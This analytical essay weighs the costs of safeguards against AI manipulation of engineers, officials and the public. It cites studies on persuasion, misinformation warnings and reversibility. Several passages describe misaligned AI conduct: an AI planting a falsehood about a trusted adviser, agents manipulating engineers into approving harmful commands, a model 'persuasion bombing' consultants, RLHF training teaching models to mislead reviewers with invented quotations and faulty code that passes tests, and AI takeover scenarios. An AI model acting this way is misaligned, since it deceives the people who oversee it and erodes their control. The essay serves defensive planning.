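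The delay also causes losses. In the earlier illustration, agents successfully manipulate engineers three times a year and the company has a 10% chance of noticing each success. On average, the first success it notices will be the tenth, after more than three years. If the safeguard then takes two years to build, because the company has to train reviewers and set up sources of information that don't run through the agent, the company will have been unprotected for over five years. Since the safeguard would avert a loss of 50 a year, waiting for the first known incident loses the company more than 250.

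### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the best argument that planners make this error. In its scenario, a politician's AI turns them against a longtime adviser. The AI never gives a sales pitch, which is the form of persuasion people tend to imagine from an AI and one a listener can recognise and resist. It has been right for months, and when the politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state ended up having to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The claim about the adviser comes in the same helpful tone as all the true ones, so the politician doesn't think to check it. The AI may not even need to lie, since it can stress the evidence on one side and leave out the rest.

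The essay responds to three objections, one of which is that governments will adopt AI too slowly to become dependent on it. It replies that adoption is already well under way, citing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. This shows that AI systems have access to officials, but the argument also needs officials to depend on them. A staffer who uses a chatbot to summarise bills can still check it against colleagues, newspapers and the bills themselves.

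Another objection is that people resist beliefs they have reason to reject. The author answers that the reasons to trust a good adviser apply to everything it tells you, and that officials who doubt it will lose out to rivals who don't. Experiments partly support this. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers, along with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, people got about 46% right without the assistant, 71% when it was accurate and 31% when it was faulty. Shaw told PsyPost that people who consulted it followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time.

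The essay attributes such trust to the AI's good record, but a good record may not be necessary. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Access to it cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9%. If people will follow a bad adviser, an AI doesn't have to be brilliant to be dangerous. Unearned trust may be easier to weaken, however. Paying people for accuracy raised it only from 9% to 16%, but Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants became far more likely to override wrong advice when they had both a reward and immediate feedback on each answer. The politician would get no such feedback, because nobody would tell them right away whether the adviser had been loyal.

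This reply is weak because it assumes that people check a claim only when it looks suspicious. They can also check a claim because of what it would lead them to do. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims a year to an official and one is a deliberate lie. Checking 50 at random gives a 5% chance of finding it. If the official instead checks the 50 that would lead to a dismissal, a large payment or some other drastic act, those 50 will include the lie about the adviser, however ordinary it sounds. This method works less well against an AI that gets its way through many small decisions, which the author also considers possible.

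The third objection is that other people, or other AI systems, will expose the lie. The author finds history discouraging here, given how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. The AI also filters what the politician reads, so a rebuttal may never arrive, and one that does is a single argument against many. A commenter raises a case that gives evidence for both sides. British police banned Israeli fans from a football match based partly on an earlier visit by their team that an AI had invented. Outsiders found the error, but only after the ban, and the local police chief resigned.

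According to the essay, other AI systems may collude instead of exposing the lie. But two systems that make the same mistake have much the same effect without colluding. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered quiz questions with advice from AI systems. The AI misled teams that had started with the right answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when two systems agreed on a wrong answer. Teams were also less likely to accept good advice when the systems disagreed. They switched answers 45% of the time when only one system was right, compared with 82% when both were.

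People can assign a second system to argue the other side, even if it has no inclination of its own to expose the first. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI's verdict when they saw it with its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two such outputs with opposite verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. The experiment supports this remedy, but nobody in it was trying to deceive the fact-checkers, so it doesn't show whether the remedy would work against a determined liar.

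The essay openly makes other worst-case assumptions too. Its AI outperforms people at every remote job, tries hard to make officials believe particular falsehoods, and resists attempts to train the habit out of it. L should include the chance that all this holds. Two planners who fully agree with the essay about how people would respond could still differ fiftyfold in what they should spend, because one puts the chance of such an AI at 1% and the other at 50%.

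### When people do check

The essay's politician never tries to verify the claim, but other evidence concerns people who do. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. (*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number as 244, which may include consultants who never tried to validate an answer.) The researchers reviewed 4,339 prompts and classified how the model responded to challenges.

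According to Walsh, the model seldom changed its recommendation when a consultant questioned it, and instead produced more statistics in support. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the working relationship. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", and one of them concludes that it compromises the whole idea of a human in the loop.

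That goes further than the study's evidence. Counting a model's tactics doesn't show that they worked, and Shen and colleagues found that such counts barely predict whether people change their minds. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation isn't necessarily a fault. Newer models may also fail in the opposite way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which models agreed with users more than other people would, and users trusted them more for it. An engineer learns little by asking "are you sure?" if the model always stands firm or always gives in. The study's most useful advice, to check the answer somewhere other than the chat, applies in both cases.

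An older experiment did measure whether people approved wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The worry is that a model can earn high ratings by being right or by seeming right. They had people judge a model's answers before and after this training, with three minutes for each question about a long story and ten minutes for each computer program. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers:

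| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, with ratings learned from judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, with ratings learned from general chatbot use | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model hardly became more accurate. It learned to invent or cherry-pick quotations from the stories, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

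The result became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was far from ordinary. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers did not receive the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this for the second setting in the table and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

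In the version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that many developers truncate texts to save computing power, and that real reviewers don't have time to read long documents either. The second point describes reviewers fairly, but it doesn't make the training typical, because a developer who noticed that the question's source was missing from the model's input would normally fix it.

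The dispute weakens the evidence that a model will accidentally learn to mislead people, which lowers the chance of an attempt and therefore L. It has much less effect on the evidence about people, because Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human part. Reviewers with three minutes and the story in front of them still approved about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers, however it came to argue as it did.

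Checking can also work. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court and tested it on 66 law students. Each of its recommendations linked to the supporting passage in the case file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. This seems to be because they could open the original document, which the assistant had not written, and see within seconds whether the quotation was there and supported the recommendation. Citations alone don't explain the improvement, because some users take their mere presence as a sign of accuracy. An engineer who has only the agent's own account of what a command will do is in a position closer to that of the reviewers in Wen's experiment.

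### Putting a rough figure on L

The court audit can be used to estimate the cost of mistakes that reviewers already make. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so a 4% rate would mean up to 1,200 wrongful judgments. The 4% comes from only seven or eight cases, so the true number could easily be from 600 to 2,400. If each wrongful judgment costs a defendant $3,000 (an invented figure), the annual loss is between $1.8 million and $7.2 million. Even this wide range is enough to justify rejecting a $20 million remedy and accepting a $200,000 one that would prevent half the errors.

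Manipulation needs a different first step, because past errors don't reveal how often an AI system will try. L is then the product of three estimates:

> L = chance that the AI tries × chance that at least one attempt succeeds × loss from a success

The second estimate assumes the people are easy to manipulate, since p already covers the possibility that they aren't. The third estimate should leave out any loss that another barrier would prevent, and it will be far larger if nobody can undo the damage. Anthropic's 0-to-10 harm scale can help sort the requests. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Most of L will usually come from the few requests near the top of the scale.

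The earlier illustration set L at 100 by multiplying a loss of 1,000 by a 10% chance that the agent would try. That skipped the second estimate, as if easily manipulated engineers always gave in. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. With the safeguard from before, which costs 2 and averts half the loss, the result depends on how many attempts the agent gets:

| Attempts | Chance that one succeeds | L | Break-even with no side harm | Break-even with a side harm of 4 |
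|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10 | 40% | 67% |
| 22, with no refusal reported | 90% | 90 | 4% | 12% |
| No limit, but each refusal has a 50% chance of stopping the agent | 18% | 18 | 22% | 46% |

(The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which probably overstates the danger.)

The previous estimate was a probability of about 15% to 40% that these engineers are easy to manipulate. In that range, both safeguards are justified if the agent can keep trying unnoticed. If it gets only one attempt, neither is clearly justified. In the last row, the safeguard with no side harm is worth having over most of the range, and the other isn't worth having at all.

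L, C and S must also cover the whole period before a replacement could be ready. A team that plans one year at a time will underestimate L for an error that would take five years to find and fix. It may also overlook the cheapest improvement in the table, which is giving engineers an easy way to report a request they have refused and suspending the agent when they report one.

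## Judging whether a failure caused by influence can be undone

How much an organisation should spend on preventing manipulation depends partly on whether it could repair the damage afterwards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the people a plan relies on are easy to manipulate. If they are, the resulting loss would be 100, and a safeguard costing 5 would prevent all of it. These figures are invented and ignore side harm. If the organisation could recover 80% of the loss, the expected loss without the safeguard would be 10% of 20, or 2, so it should wait. If it could recover nothing, the expected loss would be 10, so it should install the safeguard now. If it could recover half, the two choices would be equally good.

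An organisation that waits can still install the safeguard later, when it knows more. The calculation above leaves out the value of keeping that option.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to value this freedom. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model using a piece of land that its owner can develop now or leave alone. Development is irreversible. An owner who waits learns what the land is worth in its natural state and can then decide whether to develop it.

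Say the land is a forest that will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, while farmland in its place would certainly be worth 60. An owner who decides now compares 60 with the forest's average value of 50 and clears it. An owner who decides later will keep the forest if it is worth 100 and clear it if it is worth nothing, which gives an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the option value:

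> option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

E is the average over everything the owner might learn. Option value is never negative, because choosing with knowledge is at least as good as choosing without it. The owner should clear the forest now only if farming it during the wait would earn over 20 more than leaving it alone.

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

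Fisher points out that postponing a decision is worth something only if the decision maker will learn in the meantime and can still act on what they learn. Waiting can also do harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait.

Planners face the same difficulty with manipulation. Suppose a drill will reveal within a year whether the people in the opening example are easy to manipulate. The expected loss from each choice then depends on how much of the danger falls within that year:

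| | Install now | Never install | Wait for the drill, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing recoverable, half the danger in the first year | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Nothing recoverable, a tenth of the danger in the first year | 5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 80% recoverable, half the danger in the first year | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, waiting is best even though the organisation could recover nothing, because the drill's results come in before most of the danger arises. An irreversible loss is therefore a reason to act before it happens, though not necessarily today.

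The table assumes that the organisation will learn how manipulable its people are whatever it does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Knowledge about manipulability often depends on what the organisation does. A company that takes its engineers out of approvals never finds out whether they would have resisted. One that leaves them in place but runs no drills learns only from the incidents it notices. Waiting to learn more is therefore a poor reason for delay unless somebody is trying to find out.

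Option value also favours safeguards that are easy to remove, so if two work equally well, it is worth paying somewhat more for the more reversible one. A company can switch off an extra automated check in a minute, but it may struggle to rebuild a review team after handing oversight to machines. Government safeguards can also be hard to reverse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state which protects its citizens from harmful AI-driven culture could end up with great power over what they read and say.

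It is hard to say how much extra weight an irreversible loss deserves. The OECD found little evidence beyond a study of Costa Rican forests, in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right. Planners should probably use any extra time to estimate the size of the loss.

### Beliefs, acts and power

Manipulation can change what someone believes, what they do because of that belief, and who holds power afterwards. People may be able to reverse one of these but not the others.

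Whether anyone can undo an act depends mostly on what the act affected. In 2020, for example, a false theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. If an arsonist later stops believing the theory, the mast is still damaged, but the phone company can rebuild it whatever the arsonist believes. A team can restore a deleted file if it has a copy, but it can't make a leaked document secret again.

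A change in who holds power is harder to reverse because the new holder may control the means of reversing it. Voters who regret their choice can usually correct it at the next election, but not if the winner cancels the election or decides who may stand. An official tricked into promoting the wrong person can demote them, unless the promotion made that person the official's boss.

### How long changed opinions last

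Researchers have mostly measured effects on beliefs. In the election experiments, a third of the effect remained after a month, which is fairly typical. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* gives the same figure. In the British study of 19 language models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. The generous estimate for voters who receive campaign texts assumed that half would remain, so the top of that range should fall from 0.5% to about 0.4%.

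If an effect falls to a third of its original size in 30 days and fades at a steady rate, it halves about every 19 days. A conversation on the eve of an election would then keep nearly all its effect until the vote. But a single follow-up can't show whether the fading is steady. Most of the loss might happen in the first week, and the remaining third might last for years.

Opinions also drift back only if the persuasion stops. If the effect fades at the same steady rate, someone who has one such conversation every week will eventually shift about 4.4 times as far as someone who has just one. This assumes that each conversation adds as much as the last, which is probably too pessimistic, since people get bored and their opinions can only shift so far. Even so, the fading that makes a campaign chatbot fairly harmless offers much less protection against an assistant that someone uses every day.

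*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group that discussed something neutral. Follow-ups after ten days and two months found no significant change since the conversation. If the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up had all returned to their original beliefs, the reduction would still have been 12.7 points.

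The figures need some caution because, as Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error added stray rows to the public data. They told *Science*, which published the article, that the corrected results have the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size as the originals. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still report that the effect remained after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

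Costello's AI told people openly that it was an AI and gave them evidence against their theories, so the two-month result is about how long the effects of argument last, not those of manipulation. A belief that rests on evidence may last longer because the person can go back to the evidence. If so, the experiment is encouraging for anyone trying to correct false beliefs, including those an AI has planted.

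Repairs can also fade. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) observe that people update their beliefs very well straight after a correction but rarely sustain the change, and they link the relapse to memory failure. The effects of a long conversation about someone's own reasons for a belief may last longer than those of a standard correction, but an organisation that has found a planted falsehood should expect to correct it more than once.

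### Damage that hides itself

The main argument that failures caused by influence are unusually hard to undo is that they are hard to detect. Someone who has been skilfully manipulated sees nothing wrong, because it feels like changing their mind for good reasons. Repair can't start until somebody notices the problem, and the person best placed to notice is the one whose judgement the manipulation has damaged.

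The politician whose AI turned them against a longtime adviser faces both difficulties, and has already dismissed the person most likely to object.

The opening example can include this by splitting the recoverable share in two:

> share recovered = chance that someone notices in time × share recoverable if they do

Suppose the organisation could recover 80% of the loss, but has only a 10% chance of noticing while repair is still possible. It then recovers 8% on average, so the expected loss is 9.2 rather than 2. The organisation should therefore install the safeguard now. Waiting is better only if the chance of noticing in time is at least 62.5%. A planner who asks whether the damage is reversible, but not who would discover it, can easily reach the wrong answer.

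The online discussions of 2020 and 2021 applied the argument to whole societies, focusing on persuasion tools, or software that helps its users convince others of whatever they choose. Political and religious movements could use these tools on their own members as well as outsiders, and many members would welcome it because they want to be more faithful believers. Movements would become harder to leave, and a society made up of them would be worse at recognising problems, including this one. People could then lose influence over the future years before anything visibly went wrong. Those whose values had changed would also see no reason to change them back.

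Even those who raised this worry expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, and defences to improve too. A lack of regret is also weak evidence that a change in someone's values was harmful, because people rarely want to reverse such changes, whether they came from propaganda or from a good argument. Few people today want to bring back slavery, and nobody takes that as a sign that abolitionists manipulated them. A lack of regret shows that a change will probably last, but judging whether it was harmful requires looking at how it came about and what it led to.

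### Noticing from outside

People other than the victim can notice the manipulation. Rivals, journalists, auditors and colleagues may have reasons to look, and it hasn't affected their judgement. If ten outsiders each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a particular manipulation in time, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. That is just enough to make waiting the right choice in the example. If all ten get their information from the same AI system, the chance could be as low as 10%.

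Outsiders also have to be believed. An opposition party that exposes a lie may persuade only its own supporters. An engineer who finds a forged approval in the logs can convince colleagues much more easily, because they can check the logs themselves.

Whole countries have recovered from propaganda too. West Germany became a stable democracy within a generation of Nazi rule, though only after military defeat and foreign occupation. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, whose autocratic governments had to invest in public education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after two generations. These cases count against the claim that a society can never reason its way out of manipulation. But they don't show that the loss is small, because recovery did not bring back the people who died or the decades that others spent under dictatorship. They are also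 a selective sample, since a society that never recovered might not see itself as a victim of propaganda.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why such recoveries might not happen again. Governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. Even a dictatorship needs workers to tax and soldiers who will obey, and soldiers can refuse. Regimes that failed to meet basic human needs therefore tended to collapse eventually.

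If AI systems did most jobs, this protection would weaken. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content. Countries that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Machines in the police force also wouldn't refuse orders. Harmful ideologies have always needed enough living believers to spread them, and that limit would weaken too, because AI systems could spread them instead.

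Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce each other. For example, if people lost their wages and the state supported them, they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". They think this loss could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by AI systems, because companies and countries that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't.

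That last point affects how much of the danger a planner should count as a loss from underestimating manipulability. Gradual disempowerment couldn't happen if everyone refused to hand work over to AI, so it passes the rough test for a manipulation scenario. But most of the pressure to hand work over comes from competition, and a society whose members were impossible to deceive could still become disempowered through a series of sensible business decisions. L should therefore include only the loss that better resistance to manipulation would prevent. For example, AI-generated propaganda might stop people from agreeing to slow down.

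The permanence also depends on continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they explicitly or implicitly assume this progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled while governments still needed workers and soldiers, people would keep the leverage that earlier recoveries depended on. Someone who thinks a long stall is likely should put a lower probability on permanent disempowerment, even if they accept every other step in the argument.

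Hard-power attacks can also do permanent damage. Deaths from an engineered pandemic are irreversible, and an AI system that seized a country by force could hold it as long as one that gained power through persuasion. Hard-power attacks are usually easier to notice, so repair can start sooner, though a hidden back door in a computer network may go undiscovered for years. Planners therefore can't assume that manipulation is harder to undo, and have to assess each scenario separately.

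### Sorting scenarios

Five questions cover most of what decides whether an organisation or a society could recover:

1. What would need restoring: a belief, the result of an act, or someone's power?
2. Who besides the manipulated person could notice, and where do they get their information?
3. How long do they have before repair becomes impossible?
4. Would the AI system still be influencing people during the repair?
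5. Would the people who want to repair the damage have the power to do it?

Here is how the answers might come out for five illustrative cases:

| Case | Who could notice | Time available | Who could repair it | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves deleting the backups, and an offline copy exists for 30 days | Anyone who needs a missing file | 30 days | The same team | Yes, if someone looks in time |
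| The same deletion with no other copy | Anyone who needs a missing file | None | Nobody | No |
| A politician dismisses a loyal adviser | The adviser, and colleagues who don't rely on the AI | Until the adviser's absence leads to a serious mistake | The politician, once someone has convinced them | Partly |
| Voters elect a candidate because of false claims | Rival parties and journalists | Until the next election | Voters, if the election is fair | Mostly, apart from what the winner does in office |
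| A government no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service | Most citizens | Until the change is complete | Nobody with enough leverage | Probably not |

The two deletions involve the same engineer and the same persuasive message, but only one has a spare copy. Keeping a spare copy may be a cheaper safeguard than any measure that makes the engineer harder to persuade. In the last case, by contrast, the failure is easy to notice, but noticing it doesn't help.

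Planners will often be unsure which row applies to them, and how unsure they are can determine whether they should wait or pay for the safeguard now. In the opening example, an organisation that is 70% sure it could recover 80% of the loss, and otherwise expects to recover nothing, has an expected loss of 4.4. The safeguard costs 5, so it should wait. If it is only 60% sure, the expected loss is 5.2, and it should pay for the safeguard now.

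## What it costs to assume the public is easy to manipulate

An extra check on an engineer affects a handful of people, but a national warning about AI manipulation reaches millions, most of whom no AI system would have targeted. Even a small side harm to each of them can add up to more damage than the manipulation would have done. A planner protecting the public therefore needs to estimate S, the side harm, as carefully as p, the probability that people are easy to manipulate.

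### Whether people are gullible

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than commonly believed, because evolution should have left few humans who believed whatever they heard. Mercier (2017) says that people check a message by comparing it with what they already believe, judging whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluating its arguments. He thinks that propaganda and advertising mostly fail. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of the book, attributes lapses such as falling for quack medicine to bugs in mechanisms that usually work well.

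Research on news mostly supports him. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was about 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones. People could tell them apart, and they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. However, fact-checkers had already identified the false headlines, and these may have been easier to spot than something an AI would write to deceive a particular reader.

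The obvious objection is that some frauds succeed. Mercier admits that he once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor and to have lost his wallet. He explains that lending the money was reasonable if the man was a doctor, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face. A critical *Book Review* replies that this shows why deception is common, since some people will always exploit good manners and respect for status. False beliefs can also last for generations. The review cites research on shamans, who compete to convince their neighbours that they can influence the invisible forces behind unpredictable events. People who resist unwelcome messages may still readily accept a falsehood that suits them.

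Mercier's argument is more reassuring about elections than about fraud, which can thrive even if most people are as vigilant as he says. A swindler who writes to a million people and fools only one in 10,000 still has 100 victims.

It is also less reassuring about trusted assistants. Mercier says that changing people's minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". An assistant that someone has used every day for a year could have that trust and expertise, and its arguments could at least appear sound.

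### Fearing for other people

Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed about 600 people in Britain and the United States for *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*. The best predictor of how dangerous respondents considered misinformation to be was how much better they thought they were at spotting it than other people, especially strangers. In a second survey of about the same size, the most worried people were the most willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation.

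These correlations don't show that the fear is unjustified, since some people are better than others at spotting falsehoods. But it isn't possible for nearly everyone to be better at it than most people. Altay and Acerbi cite a 2016 American survey in which 88% of respondents said that fake news had caused confusion about current events, while 84% were at least somewhat confident that they could identify it themselves.

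People may be less complacent about AI. *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026) reports a survey with 726 responses in which people recognised that AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them too.

Planners can check themselves for this bias by asking what an AI would have to say to make them vote for a party they dislike. If they think nothing would work, they need a reason to think other voters are different. The check isn't conclusive, because planners may underestimate how easily they could be persuaded.

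### The 2024 elections

At the start of 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts and policymakers ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years. The Forum attributed much of the growing concern to AI's potential to flood the world with false narratives. Commentators predicted that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), automated propaganda and personalized arguments would damage that year's elections.

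Sceptics answered that political persuasion is extremely difficult. People reject claims that conflict with their existing views, and they choose which sources to follow. Trust takes years to earn. Even when someone changes their mind, the change often fades quickly and seldom affects their vote. A propagandist with a new AI tool would also have to compete with established media for attention, and the people most interested in false stories mostly agreed with them already.

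The outcome was closer to what the sceptics expected. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms around the year's major elections. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report hadn't spread far either. Both companies were judging their own products and could count only what they or their partners found. The Forum's experts also gave a ranking rather than a number of votes or incidents, so no outcome could strictly have proved them wrong.

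Warnings to the public could explain why the elections went well only if they prevented most of the harm, and experiments on warnings have found much smaller effects.

Results from 2025 and 2026 weaken the sceptics' claim that people are hard to persuade even when they are listening. In experiments, conversations with AI systems have moved opinions by nearly 13 points and changed some people's voting intentions. The claim that it is hard to get people's attention has held up much better, since few voters reply to a campaign's chatbot. A planner who dismissed AI propaganda in 2024 because "arguments don't change minds" was right about the elections, but partly for the wrong reason.

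### Money spent on defences that avert little

Past alarms about misinformation have prompted a lot of work, including the founding of about 50 independent fact-checking organisations between 2016 and 2018. Whether the money spent on such efforts is worthwhile depends on how much harm there is to prevent and how much of it they prevent.

Suppose a government spends $1 per voter (an invented figure) on a course that halves the success of political chatbots. By the earlier estimate, texting a million voters would change 200 to 5,000 votes, so the course would protect 100 to 2,500 votes, at a cost of $400 to $10,000 each. If there is a one-in-four chance that anyone will send the texts, the expected cost rises to $1,600 to $40,000 per vote. The course might still be worthwhile if it also protected people against fraud, but the government would need evidence of that.

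Defences can also target the wrong thing. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 41 studies in which tailoring messages to a reader's personality, a common worry, had a negligible effect on behaviour. An expensive system to block personality targeting would therefore prevent little harm, even if the messages themselves were persuasive.

A further problem with training people to recognise manipulation is that they have to use the training when nobody reminds them. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that trained people are better at naming manipulative techniques when asked, but that it is less clear whether they notice them unprompted. People also have to want the training. Participants in Johnson and Madsen (2024), *Inoculation hesitancy*, thought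 they were better than average at detecting misinformation and that other people would benefit more from training. They rated their own likelihood of taking part as only moderate.

### Doubting what is true

A warning can make people believe fewer lies simply by making them believe less of everything. In autumn 2022, researchers tested this with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Everyone outside the control group saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or coverage of misinformation. All participants then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale.

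Here are three of the American results compared with the control group:

| Type of post | Change in belief in false claims | Change in belief in true claims | Break-even share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that names the source of a false claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | 23% |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | 47% |
| The same kind of coverage, with the context that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 | 33% |

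The last column, calculated from the other two, assumes that believing a false claim and doubting a true one do equal harm. If a post lowers belief in false claims by a and in true claims by b, it does more good than harm only when the share of claims people see that are false is above b/(a + b). For ordinary news coverage to do more good than harm, nearly half of the claims people see would have to be false. Most people encounter far less misinformation than that. If believing a false claim is five times as harmful as doubting a true one, the three thresholds fall to about 6%, 15% and 9%.

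In Poland, four of the six kinds of post made people significantly more doubtful of true claims, while only the two kinds of fact-check significantly reduced belief in false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped that a fact-check would do less harm if it focused on the claim instead of the culprit. That version did not significantly increase doubt about true claims in the United States, but it did in Poland, where the version that named the culprit did not.

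People's trust in institutions such as the press, scientists and government mostly stayed the same. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects, including the useful ones, had disappeared.

The same problem arises with psychological inoculation, which exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation in the hope that they will resist it later. More than a million people have played *Bad News*, a free online game in which players gain followers by spreading misinformation and learn six common techniques. In early evaluations, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. But they could have become either better at telling true headlines from false ones or more suspicious of all headlines.

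Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used signal detection theory to measure players' ability to tell true news from false separately from their general tendency to call news false. When the true and false headlines were comparable, *Bad News* and a similar game made players call both kinds false more often without making them better at telling them apart. In one experiment with 1,216 players, that ability improved by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, while the tendency to call news false rose by 0.37. Four other teams later repeated one of the original experiments with more true posts. Playing the game reduced belief in the true posts as much, or almost as much, as in the false ones.

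One large study seemed to be an exception. Among 1,002 people in India, players improved at telling true headlines from false ones by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. They found no significant improvement, but their sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and each set had only two true headlines.

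Defenders of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so combining them wouldn't correct any flaw they share, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise. He also counts the experiment in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong as independent evidence against inoculation, although it tested other kinds of warning.

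By contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more willing to call information false but no better at telling true from false. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) also challenge the methods of an earlier, widely cited review that favoured inoculation.

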